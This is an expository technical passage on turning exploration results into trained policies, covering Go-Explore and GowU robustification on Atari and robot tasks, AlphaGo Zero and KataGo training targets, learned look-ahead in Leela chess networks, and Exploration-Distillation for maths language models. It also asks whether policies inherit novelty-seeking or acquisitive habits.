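Robustification from a single demonstration was unreliable in the 2019 version of Go-Explore. Ecoffet and colleagues succeeded in only 40% of their attempts to robustify trajectories that completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. When they used ten demonstrations at once, all five attempts succeeded. The program chose one of the ten at random for each episode and tracked a separate reset point for each demonstration.

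The two success rates measure slightly different things. A run with ten demonstrations succeeded as soon as the agent could match any one of them from the start of the game, and Ecoffet and colleagues also lowered the threshold for moving back from 20% to 10%. Still, being able to abandon nine demonstrations is useful in itself. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a "busy-highway problem", in which a search in a deterministic world finds a route between the cars on a motorway and selects it over a bridge because it is shorter. No policy could repeat that crossing reliably, but if another demonstration takes the bridge, training can use that one instead.

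The five policies averaged 43,763 points and completed the first level in 99.8% of games. One of them also completed the second level every time.

Robustification was less successful on Pitfall. With game-specific knowledge, the search found trajectories that averaged 70,264 points, but robustification failed on all five full-length trajectories that Ecoffet and colleagues tried. They suspect that the network couldn't distinguish similar-looking places. The search program had access to the room number, while the network received only the screen and had to rely on memory of where it had been. This is hard to learn when the agent is loaded into the middle of a game without the history of earlier rooms. Training succeeded after they cut the trajectories to about half the game's length, and the resulting policies averaged 59,494 points, compared with 45,643 for the best demonstration.

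*First return, then explore* extended the tests to eleven games without using game-specific knowledge. The table gives the average scores of the trajectories the search found and of the policies after robustification, with the corresponding figures for GowU in the last two columns.

| Game | Ecoffet and colleagues: search | Policy | Mhammedi and Cohan: search | Policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Berzerk | 131,216 | 197,376 | – | – |
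| Bowling | 247 | 260 | – | – |
| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 | – | – |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | – | – |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | – | – |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 | – | – |
| Skiing | −4,242 | −3,660 | – | – |
| Solaris | 20,306 | 19,671 | – | – |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 | – | – |
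| Venture (GowU) | – | – | 5,012 | 6,436 |

Go-Explore's policies scored higher than the search on seven games, though on Pitfall the gain was only nine points. Both reached the maximum score on Freeway, and the policies scored lower on Gravitar, Solaris and Venture. The search played without randomness and the policies played with sticky actions, so a lower score may only mean that some of the search's actions were too risky to repeat. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the gains partly to reinforcement learning, which is better than the search at making fine improvements to the score. Having ten demonstrations also helps the policies, since the reported search scores are averages over good and bad runs.

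In Ecoffet and colleagues' shelf task for a simulated robot arm, PPO alone earned no reward in a billion frames. After robustification on found trajectories, the arm succeeded in 99% of trials. The trajectories already led to the reward, so the policy could learn from them without any tendency to explore.

### GowU's results and what they cost

GowU's policies scored higher than its search in all three Atari games, and roughly doubled the search's score on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Mhammedi and Cohan trained ten policies for each game, each on a separate set of ten demonstrations, and repeated each training run with five random seeds. On Montezuma's Revenge, the weakest of the ten policies averaged 130,501 points and the strongest 263,111. These comparisons slightly favor the policies, as Go-Explore's do, because the search score is an average over 100 runs.

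On Venture, robustification lowered Go-Explore's score but raised GowU's. GowU's search already included sticky actions, so its trajectories may have relied less on moves that noise would disrupt, but the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure. On Pitfall, GowU's search treated any loss of points as death, while the trained policy could accept a small penalty on the way to a treasure. This probably accounts for part of the policy's gain.

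Success rates were also high on the robot tasks. The simulated hand drove in a nail with a hammer in 100.0% of test runs, opened a door in 98.1% and moved a ball to its target in 95.2%. A four-legged robot reached the goal of a large maze in 96.1%. These policies worked from camera images. During the backward phase, the program kept the goal and objects in their demonstration positions. It varied the positions once the agent could start from the beginning, so the policy had to work with arrangements that were not in any demonstration.

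Training the policies took more frames than finding the demonstrations. Mhammedi and Cohan trained each Atari policy for 15 to 20 billion frames, while one exploration run took 400 to 600 million. Since each policy needs ten exploration runs, training took about four or five times as many frames as exploration on Montezuma's Revenge and about three times as many on the other games. For the robots, the median training run took about 80 times as many frames as ten average searches on the ball task, but only about 1.2 times as many on the maze.

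Ecoffet and colleagues were also surprised that robustification needed more resources than exploration. One search took about 27 hours on a machine with 22 processor cores, while training one policy took 2.4 days on 16 graphics processors. Their frame count also compares one search with one policy. Ten searches of 1.2 billion frames each would have used 12 billion frames, more than the 4.35 billion used in training.

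The size of these budgets matters more than their exact ratio in determining what ends up in the weights. In GowU, the network plays billions of frames in which only the game's own reward counts and unfamiliar states earn nothing. A tendency to seek out new places would have to appear in the network's own play and survive all that training, even though discounting lowers the return whenever the tendency delays a reward.

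### Play beyond the third level

Go-Explore's policies can progress far beyond the end of their demonstrations. In the experiments with game-specific knowledge, Ecoffet and colleagues ended each demonstration when it completed level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge. The trained policies completed 49.7 levels on average and scored 666,474 points. In many games the agent didn't die, and play stopped only because of a 400,000-frame limit. With the limit removed, the best run completed 1,441 levels in almost 29 hours of play and scored over 18 million points. The policies in *First return, then explore* averaged 1,731,645 points under the 400,000-frame limit.

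The levels after the third are nearly identical to it, apart from the score on the screen and the timing of hazards such as laser beams. An agent that keeps collecting keys and treasure for a whole day looks acquisitive, but the network was receiving almost the same images again and responding as it had learned to. That takes some robustness to changes in timing but no exploration, since there was hardly anything new to find. The longest run completed a level about every 72 seconds on average, so the agent can't have spent long on side trips, although it is hard to say how long without knowing the fastest possible time for a level.

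The search isn't needed to explain the collecting either. Montezuma's Revenge gives points for picking up keys and treasure, and the policy was trained on those points. The search program also favored states with more keys, but a network trained on the reward alone would learn to take keys anyway. A general tendency to collect things would show only if the policy gathered items that earn no points, and nearly everything worth gathering in this game earns points. Testing for that tendency would require adding worthless items, or removing the points for gems, and seeing whether the frozen policy still went after them.

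Salimans and Chen's original experiment gives a partial comparison, because its demonstration came from a person rather than a search program. The person played with a tool that could rewind the game and scored 71,500 points. The trained policy scored higher in about 12 minutes of play, compared with 15 for the demonstration, partly by picking up more diamonds. So backward training can increase gathering even when the demonstration doesn't come from a novelty-seeking search.

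Reward clipping may strengthen this. On Montezuma's Revenge, both the 2019 version of Go-Explore and GowU clip each reward to at most 1 during training, so a small pick-up counts as much as a 1,000-point gem. PPO then favours many rewards over large ones. If a policy trained this way seems to favour minor items too much, the clipping is a simpler explanation than the search's archive.

Pitfall is a slightly harder test of whether the policies can play beyond their demonstrations. The shortened trajectories covered about half a game, and the policies outscored the best of them by almost 14,000 points on average. Ecoffet and colleagues think the difference is too large to come from small optimisations and take it as a sign that the policies generalise. However, each policy trained on four demonstrations, so it may have collected treasures from several of them without searching for new ones.

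Some evidence suggests that policies do not inherit the search's preference for new places. GowU's search broke ties in favour of unfamiliar states, but several of its best policies on Montezuma's Revenge stay around two familiar rooms, waiting for the first key to reappear. Salimans and Chen's agent also used a key that had reappeared, which let it take a different route from its demonstration. The two researchers had not known that keys could reappear.

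## Expert iteration: alternating search and imitation

Expert iteration alternates between search and training. A search improves on the network's choice of moves, the network trains to match the search, and the improved network guides the next search. Researchers developed the method on board games, where a program can try out moves in advance because it has the exact rules. Go-Explore's original version and GowU, by contrast, finish searching before backward training begins, so nothing the policy learns can improve the search.

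### One round of the loop

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with stones. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The expert explores from one position at a time, and the apprentice generalises the results to positions that the expert has never searched. A round has four steps:

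1. The current network plays against itself, and the program keeps positions from these games.
2. The program runs a tree search from each position, using the network to decide which moves deserve attention.
3. A network trains to predict what the search preferred in each position.
4. The program builds the next round's search around this new network.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, a standard scheme for improving a policy in repeated steps. Expert iteration looks several moves ahead at each step, while the simplest version of the scheme looks only one move ahead.

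The usual expert is Monte Carlo tree search. It runs many simulations from the current position, called the root. Each simulation follows moves down a tree of positions until it reaches one that isn't in the tree yet. The program adds that position, estimates how good it is, and updates the average value of every move that led there.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, uses a similar loop. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that outputs both a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its search plays each move as it goes, so the games come from the search and the network together. During a simulation in position $s$, the program follows the move $a$ with the largest value of

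$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through move $a$, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave it, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have taken it. The sum runs over all moves $b$ from the position, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how strongly the search explores.

Suppose that after 100 simulations, moves A, B and C have been tried 80, 19 and 1 times, with prior probabilities from the network of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and average evaluations of 0.55, 0.50 and −0.10. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 1.1$, adding the exploration term to each average gives totals of about 0.63, 0.67 and 0.45. The next simulation therefore tries B, which has a slightly lower average than A but has been tried much less often. C has the largest exploration term, 0.55, but its one evaluation was so low that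 its total is still the smallest.

After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly $\pi$ favours the most visited moves. The program stores $\pi$ with the position and, once the game ends, with the winner. The network then trains to minimise

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

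Here $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and $v$ is the network's prediction of $z$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds the network's move probabilities and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search's. The weights are $\theta$, and the constant $c$ sets a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. The middle term is the behaviour-cloning loss, except that the network has to match a distribution over moves instead of a single demonstrated action.

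Anthony and colleagues tested whether that change matters. They trained one network on the move the search chose and another on the visit shares, using the same 100,000 positions. The two networks failed to predict the search's move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions respectively. But the network trained on visit shares was stronger by about 50 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly equally good, so the network can be less accurate in those positions and more accurate where the choice matters.

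Each training target preserves very little of the search. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations per move and keeps only one number per legal move. The training data omits the search tree, the rejected lines, and the order in which the program tried them.

### How exploration enters the data

Even so, visit counts contain traces of exploration, because the program visits some moves only to find out whether they are any good.

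Random noise at the root is one source. Before each search, AlphaGo Zero mixes the network's probabilities with noise:

$$P(s,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

The noise $\eta$ comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which tends to put most of its weight on a few moves. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1% and the noise gives it 20%, the search starts with about 5.1%, some fifty times the network's probability. Silver and colleagues add the noise so that the search may try any move. The search can still reject bad moves, but it has to visit them first, and those visits count towards the target.

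Temperature affects which positions enter the training set. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero sets $\tau = 1$ and picks moves in proportion to their visits, so it sometimes plays its second or third choice. After that, it nearly always plays the most visited move. Temperature can also change the target itself, which is explicit in the version of the formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Visits of 600, 150 and 50 give targets of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06 at $\tau = 1$, but about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.01 at $\tau = 0.5$.

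Odd positions are useful in the training set because they give the network practice at responding to moves that good players would avoid. Anthony and colleagues saw a related benefit when they added 300,000 positions from the network's own play, each labelled by the search. The network gained 120 Elo points.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, adds a third source, forced visits. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, noticed that a good move suggested by the noise might get a poor first evaluation, after which the search would ignore it. KataGo therefore gives every root move that has received at least one visit a minimum number of visits:

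$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{2\,P(s,a)\sum_b N(s,b)}$$

With 800 visits in total, a move whose probability after noise is 0.05 gets at least $\sqrt{2 \times 0.05 \times 800} \approx 9$ visits. This minimum grows more slowly than the total number of visits, so for a bad move it becomes a negligible share of a long enough search.

### Pruning the targets

Most of the moves that the noise suggests are bad. If KataGo trained on the raw counts, the network would learn to predict the extra visits, so Wu removes them before the counts become a target. The program leaves the most visited move's count alone. It subtracts up to the forced number of visits from every other move, stopping before the lower count would make the selection formula prefer that move to the most visited one. It also removes any move that this leaves with a single visit. If a forced move turns out to be good, it keeps the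 visits that the formula would have given it anyway.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose a search makes 800 visits to three moves, and 40 of the third move's visits were forced and would not have happened otherwise:

| Move | Visits | Target without pruning | Visits after pruning | Target with pruning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 600 | 0.75 | 600 | 0.79 |
| Second | 150 | 0.19 | 150 | 0.20 |
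| Third | 50 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.01 |

(Forty is too many for a realistic case. With 800 visits, KataGo's formula could force 40 only on a move that already had all the probability.)

A network that matched the unpruned target exactly and picked moves at random from its output would play the third move about once in 16 such positions. With pruning, that falls to once in 76. The difference matters even for a network that always plays its most probable move, which is the first move either way, because the network's probabilities guide the search in the next round. Wu notes that when all moves look equally good, the selection formula visits them roughly in proportion to those probabilities. The extra visits in one round can therefore lead to more visits in the next, even without new noise. In his informal tests, some alternative selection formulas made the program stronger in matches but disrupted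 training when nothing like pruning corrected the targets.

Wu compares the output of two small networks on the same board. The one trained with forced visits and pruning gives less probability to many bad moves near the edges. In a two-day training run, removing both techniques lowered KataGo's rating from 1,329 to 1,276, and the version without them needed about 1.25 times as much training to reach the same strength. Since Wu removed both together, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of pruning alone. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) also tests the two techniques together, in a different variant of the method, and reports that adding them let it learn from fewer samples.

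Pruning leaves some exploration in the data. The target still includes visits that a move received through the ordinary exploration term, and the network still trains on unusual positions that the program reached by playing a less visited move. Wu's technique lets the designer explore widely during the search without teaching the network to spread its moves equally widely. Wu sees no reason why the best spread for the search should also be the best for the network.

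Some newer systems don't use visit counts in their targets. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses Gumbel AlphaZero, which searches only a limited set of moves at the root and gradually drops the weaker ones. Gumbel AlphaZero builds the target from the estimated value of each move, using the network's own estimate for moves it hasn't visited. Extra visits to a move therefore improve its value estimate but don't directly increase its probability in the target. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) tests another way of turning search values into a better policy in chess and 9×9 Go.

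### The same network with and without search

In AlphaGo Zero, search still made the finished network much stronger, so training had not transferred everything the search could do. Silver and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 Elo with five seconds per move. The raw network, which looked at each position once and played its most probable move, reached 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

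The raw network was still strong by the standards of a few years earlier. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament while using search on 176 graphics processors. Later networks are stronger. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's network is competitive with top professionals without any search. Many results that once required search can therefore be obtained from the weights alone.

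Anthony and colleagues' Hex experiment helps explain why a gap remains between the network and the search. Their network was trained on a plain search with 10,000 simulations per move and then won 87 of 162 games against it, so by this measure it had matched the search. When the network was used to guide a new search, that search beat the plain one in 97% of games, although using the network halved its speed. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%. Improving the network also improves the search it guides, so the network remains weaker than that search even after matching the previous one.

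The gap therefore can't show how much of the search procedure the network has learned. The network could have memorised good responses to familiar patterns, or it could be working through future moves internally to a limited extent. An external search could do better in either case, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell the two apart.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess. It remains among the strongest engines, and *Chessformer* (2026) reports that configurations with a newer network design have beaten the long-time champion, Stockfish, in elite tournaments. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied one of Leela's earlier networks, which had trained on the results of a previous model's searches, with the search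 switched off.

To find positions in which a good player has to think ahead, they started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In a typical puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player's next move, the third overall, shows why the first was good. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

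In one experiment, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied its activations for one square into a run on the original board, and measured how much less likely the correct first move became. The drop was unusually large for the square where the third move would land. In one middle layer, it was equivalent on average to going from 50% to 13%. The drop was much smaller for most other squares.

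They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, substantially reduced the correct move's chances in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the third move's destination square from the network's activations. Its accuracy was 92%, compared with 15% for the same classifier trained on a network with random weights.

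Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so their results don't show whether the network compares alternatives as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The signal for the seventh move was weak but stronger than in a random network. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests it had evaluated both. The effects varied considerably with the type of position.

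More recent work supports the idea that the network considers several lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke a Leela network's computation into simpler parts and found that it reasons about tactical possibilities in parallel. The external search, by contrast, runs one simulation after another and uses the visit counts so far to choose the next line. It can run thousands more simulations on a difficult position, while the network passes every position through the same fixed layers.

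So the network has learned to look ahead, but none of these studies found the tree search's rule for choosing which moves to explore. It is also unclear whether the look-ahead came from imitating a search. Predicting a strong player's move in a tactical position probably requires some look-ahead, whoever produced the training data. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites work by Bush and colleagues that found planning in an agent trained by model-free reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Such training gives the agent no search to imitate.

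### A habit that the targets did not ask for

Sandmann and colleagues also found that the network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. They checked which move the network would have played at each layer, and in many puzzles the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the final one. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They found the signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles too.

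The correct move was usually forceful and often gave up a piece, while the network tended to play a quieter move. Its later layers gave more weight to protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activations to counter this caution, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But the caution also has some value. In their tournament, removing the network's final layer lowered its rating by about 600 Elo points.

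One possible explanation was that the training targets themselves favoured quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles with its original settings. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The puzzles had probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the target would have favoured the correct move. The researchers think the network learned to play cautiously in ordinary positions, where caution usually works, and did the same in these unusual ones.

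This matters for acquisitive tendencies as well, because a designer can remove unwanted exploration from every target and still get a policy with an unwanted habit in positions that the training set doesn't cover. Inspecting the targets would not reveal the habit. In chess, an external search can often correct the mistake, but a policy deployed without its search lacks this correction. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine recovered the forgotten puzzles with enough search, though the final layer's preference meant that this took more computation.

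### Looking ahead and seeking novelty

An agent that looks ahead chooses a move by working out what it will lead to, whereas a novelty-seeking agent prefers moves that lead somewhere unfamiliar. An agent could look ahead to find novelty, but nothing in AlphaGo Zero's training rewards this. Its loss contains the winner of the game and the move probabilities produced by the search, and the search evaluates positions by how likely the player is to win from them.

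The exploration term affects which lines the program examines before it moves. It resembles a novelty bonus because it favours moves with few visits, but it counts only visits within the current search tree. A position that has occurred in a million earlier games gets the same bonus as one the program has never encountered, if the network's probabilities and the visit counts match. The term also matters less as evidence accumulates, and the search increasingly selects moves with high values.

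AlphaGo Zero went through a phase in which it seemed too eager to capture stones. Silver and colleagues show three self-play games from different stages of training. After three hours, the program focuses greedily on captures, as human beginners do. By 70 hours, it plays a balanced game with several battles at once. Captures often help to win, so a weak player may overvalue them, and further training on game outcomes seems to have corrected this. Three selected games are weak evidence, but they are consistent with what happened to detours under backward training.

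A tree search can be made to seek novelty. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that tracks how uncertain the learned model is from having seen too little data, and looks for routes into the uncertain areas. It solved versions of Deep Sea, a standard test of exploration, that ordinary AlphaZero-style programs practically could not. Using the visit counts from such a search as training targets would teach the network to move towards unfamiliar states, at least while they remained unfamiliar. To keep the discoveries without this preference, a designer could produce the targets with a second search that has the uncertainty bonus switched off.

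The experiments on Leela can't show whether its network has any bias towards unfamiliar positions. They used puzzles with one clearly winning move, so they would not have detected a bias that affects only choices between equally good moves.

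## Separate explorer and student language models

KataGo's pruning removes exploratory visits from the network's training targets. Punjwani and Goldblum go further by using a separate network to explore. Their method, Exploration-Distillation, is for language models that solve maths problems. They train one copy of a model, the explorer, with a novelty bonus. They train another copy, the student, on a small selection of the explorer's correct solutions, without the bonus.

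Both copies learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each copy writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the solutions that pass more likely. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that this reward covers only a narrow part of what a language model can do. A model could forget most of its general knowledge and still get full reward on maths, so training cannot detect or repair the damage that exploration does to its other abilities.

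### The explorer's reward

For a solution $\tau$, the explorer's reward is

$$r_{\text{explorer}}(\tau) = r_{\text{correct}}(\tau) + \lambda\, r_{\text{novelty}}(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{correct}}(\tau)=+1] + r_{\text{overlong}}(\tau)$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise, so wrong answers get no bonus. The weight $\lambda$ scales the bonus, and the last term subtracts up to 1 from solutions that approach the length limit.

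If $\lambda = 0.5$, a correct solution with a novelty of 0.4 earns a reward of 1.2, or 0.2 with the full penalty for length. A wrong solution earns at most −1, so a correct one always scores higher, however large $\lambda$ is. When Punjwani and Goldblum also gave the bonus to wrong answers, training became unstable because the model could earn reward by writing unfamiliar nonsense.

The bonus can still make correct but familiar solutions less likely. The training algorithm, DAPO, compares each solution's score with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem, and makes solutions that score below the average less likely. If nearly all of the group are correct, a correct but familiar solution can score below that average.

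### Random network distillation

The novelty term is an adaptation of random network distillation, the method GowU uses to rate game states. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced it as a bonus for Atari agents. For an observation $x$, the bonus is the squared error of the predictor network $\hat f$, with weights $\theta$, in reproducing the output of the fixed random network $f$, called the target:

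$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x;\theta) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

To check that this error measures novelty, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that other digit they included, the lower the predictor's error was on new images of it.

An earlier type of bonus rewarded errors in predicting what the agent would see next. An agent with this bonus can get stuck in front of a television showing static, since it can never predict the next picture. Random network distillation avoids this by training the predictor on a target that is always the same for a given observation. In the Atari tests, an agent with the older bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, because sticky actions made each crossing unpredictable.

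Agents trained on both the game's score and a random network distillation bonus often kept playing with dangerous objects after collecting all the rewards they could reliably get, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that they do this because such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in their experience. This habit is close to an acquisitive tendency in a policy's weights, and training a separate explorer is one way to keep it out of the model that people use.

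For language models, Punjwani and Goldblum apply the method to the explorer's hidden states, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text:

$$r_{\text{novelty}} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + e_3}{3}, \qquad e_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{512}\sum_{i=1}^{512} \big(\hat y_{j,i} - y_{j,i}\big)^2}$$

The errors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ come from three layers, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the model's depth. Each layer has its own target and predictor, and both receive that layer's average hidden state over the whole solution. The target turns this average into 512 numbers, $y_{j,i}$, and the predictor's estimates of them are $\hat y_{j,i}$. The formula doesn't distinguish a new method from new wording, so the explorer can earn the bonus with either.

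### From explorer to student

After training the explorer, the program selects data for the student:

1. It keeps solutions that have the correct final answer, finish within a token budget and contain no repetition loops.
2. For each problem, it keeps only the shortest of these.
3. It caps the set at 500 solutions per round.

The student starts from the same model as the explorer. It first trains on the selected solutions for two passes by ordinary imitation, then trains with DAPO without a novelty term. Each round's student becomes the starting point for the next round's explorers and student. Several explorers can train in parallel and pool their solutions. Over four rounds, Punjwani and Goldblum lower $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 0.25.

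As in expert iteration, each improved student leads to better data, but the method has no tree search. The predictor network holds the record of what the explorer has already tried, and the program resets this network for every explorer and every round. The student never receives that record. It also gets only one solution per problem, so its data contain no example of solving a problem one way and then trying another.

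### Accuracy for the same amount of training

Punjwani and Goldblum tested the method on three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-3B. Unless stated otherwise, each run had 300 reinforcement learning updates, with 16 solutions to each of four problems per update. Exploration-Distillation used 200 of the 300 updates to train the explorers and 100 to train the student. The baselines included ordinary DAPO, DAPO with the novelty bonus added directly, and DAPO with 1,200 updates.

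The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks: the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams of AIME (an American school competition), MATH500, and Minerva-Math. Two easier benchmarks, AMC23 and GSM8K, left little room for improvement. Pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that are correct, and pass@64 is the percentage of problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B pass@1 | pass@64 | Qwen3-4B pass@1 | pass@64 | Ministral-3-3B pass@1 | pass@64 |
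|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 43.42 | 73.82 | 61.06 | 79.86 | 27.95 | 56.50 |
| DAPO | 45.63 | 74.64 | 62.58 | 81.14 | 29.63 | 60.12 |
| DAPO, four times the updates | 47.28 | 76.24 | 63.64 | 82.82 | 30.90 | 62.36 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.08 | 74.43 | 62.20 | 80.82 | 29.21 | 59.22 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.93 | 77.83 | 64.69 | 84.50 | 32.16 | 64.59 |
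| Exploration-Distillation, full | 51.81 | 83.04 | 66.50 | 87.63 | 34.76 | 72.56 |

The full method beat ordinary DAPO by 4 to 6 points on pass@1 and by 6 to 12 on pass@64. On Qwen3-1.7B with a fixed budget, extra rounds improved pass@1 more than extra explorers did. The gains levelled off at about three explorers and four rounds.

Two of the baseline rows look calculated rather than measured. Punjwani and Goldblum report seven values of pass@k for each of three models, or 21 entries per method. In all 21, DAPO with four times the updates lies halfway between ordinary DAPO and one round of Exploration-Distillation, to within about 0.01 points. DAPO with the bonus lies three-quarters of the way from the base model to ordinary DAPO, just as closely and also in all 21 entries. Separate training runs would hardly ever produce such exact fractions.

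Punjwani and Goldblum say they have released their code and checkpoints, so other researchers can rerun both baselines. Until someone does, the table is poor evidence that longer training fails to catch up, or that a direct bonus lowers maths accuracy. (In a separate sweep of bonus weights, with three seeds, the direct bonus did lower accuracy.) The comparison with ordinary DAPO doesn't show the same pattern.

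### What the student kept

Punjwani and Goldblum take the higher pass@k as a sign that the student writes more varied correct solutions. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, explain why this doesn't follow. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds half the time with one method gets the same pass@64 as a model that succeeds half the time with five. A higher average pass@64 shows that the student can solve more problems, which is valuable, but the variety of its methods has to be measured separately.

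Punjwani and Goldblum measure semantic diversity with a classifier that judges whether two solutions take the same approach. They group the solutions to each problem accordingly and divide the number of groups by the number of solutions. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.100 before training and 0.096 after DAPO. The student scored 0.120 after one round and 0.143 after the full method. With 64 solutions per problem, a score of 0.100 would mean about six approaches, and 0.143 about nine.

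Averaged over the three models, the explorers' semantic diversity stayed about the same across rounds, while the student's rose and nearly matched it by the fourth. Punjwani and Goldblum suggest that explorers starting from a better student solve more problems, so a wider range of solutions passes the filter.

In contrast, the student's lexical diversity, the share of four-word sequences that are distinct, fell over the rounds even as its accuracy improved. Keeping only the shortest solution probably explains much of this drop, because it removes extra wording without changing the approach.

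A sweep of the bonus weight on Qwen3-1.7B shows how much variety was passed on in a single round. Before training, the model had a lexical diversity of 0.311 and gave 8.94 different final answers per AIME 2024 problem.

| Bonus weight $\lambda$ | Lexical diversity: explorer | Student | Different final answers: explorer | Student |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 0.403 | 0.346 | 11.60 | 9.63 |
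| 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.357 | 12.61 | 9.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.478 | 0.363 | 14.44 | 10.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.534 | 0.335 | 16.28 | 9.30 |
| 2.0 | 0.550 | 0.283 | 23.61 | 7.87 |

Up to $\lambda = 0.75$, a more varied explorer produced a slightly more varied student. The explorer was most varied at $\lambda = 2$, but the student was less varied than the untrained model, though more accurate.

An AIME problem has only one correct answer, so at least 22 of the explorer's 23.61 different answers at $\lambda = 2$ were wrong. At moderate weights, the student also gave a wider variety of wrong answers than the base model, even though the correctness filter had left only correct solutions for it to imitate.

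The explorer may not be responsible for all of the student's extra variety. Rath and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on the shortest correct solution from its own samples, with no explorer and no novelty bonus. In all three runs, the model became less certain of each next word and gave more different answers, while ordinary reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell slightly, so this kind of fine-tuning could explain part of the student's variety but not its higher scores. The explorer does have some effect, since the student's diversity changes with $\lambda$. A run with $\lambda = 0$ would show how much the explorer adds, but the reported tables don't include one.

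The semantic measurements make it likely that the student learned a wider range of approaches. But they cover wrong solutions as well as correct ones, so they don't directly measure variety among correct solutions.

They also don't show whether the student seeks novelty. The student generates each test solution without access to its others, so it has no way to avoid repeating them. It could still have a fixed preference for unusual methods, even where the usual one works, but Punjwani and Goldblum did not test for this. Training would also have had less opportunity to remove such a preference from their student than from GowU's policies. GowU's policies train for several times as many frames as the search takes, while this student gets half as many updates as the explorers.

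### Side effects on other abilities

Punjwani and Goldblum also tested the models on general knowledge, logic puzzles and instruction following. DAPO with the direct novelty bonus scored modestly below the base model on these tests, while the Exploration-Distillation student did not. They attribute the difference to training the student without the bonus.

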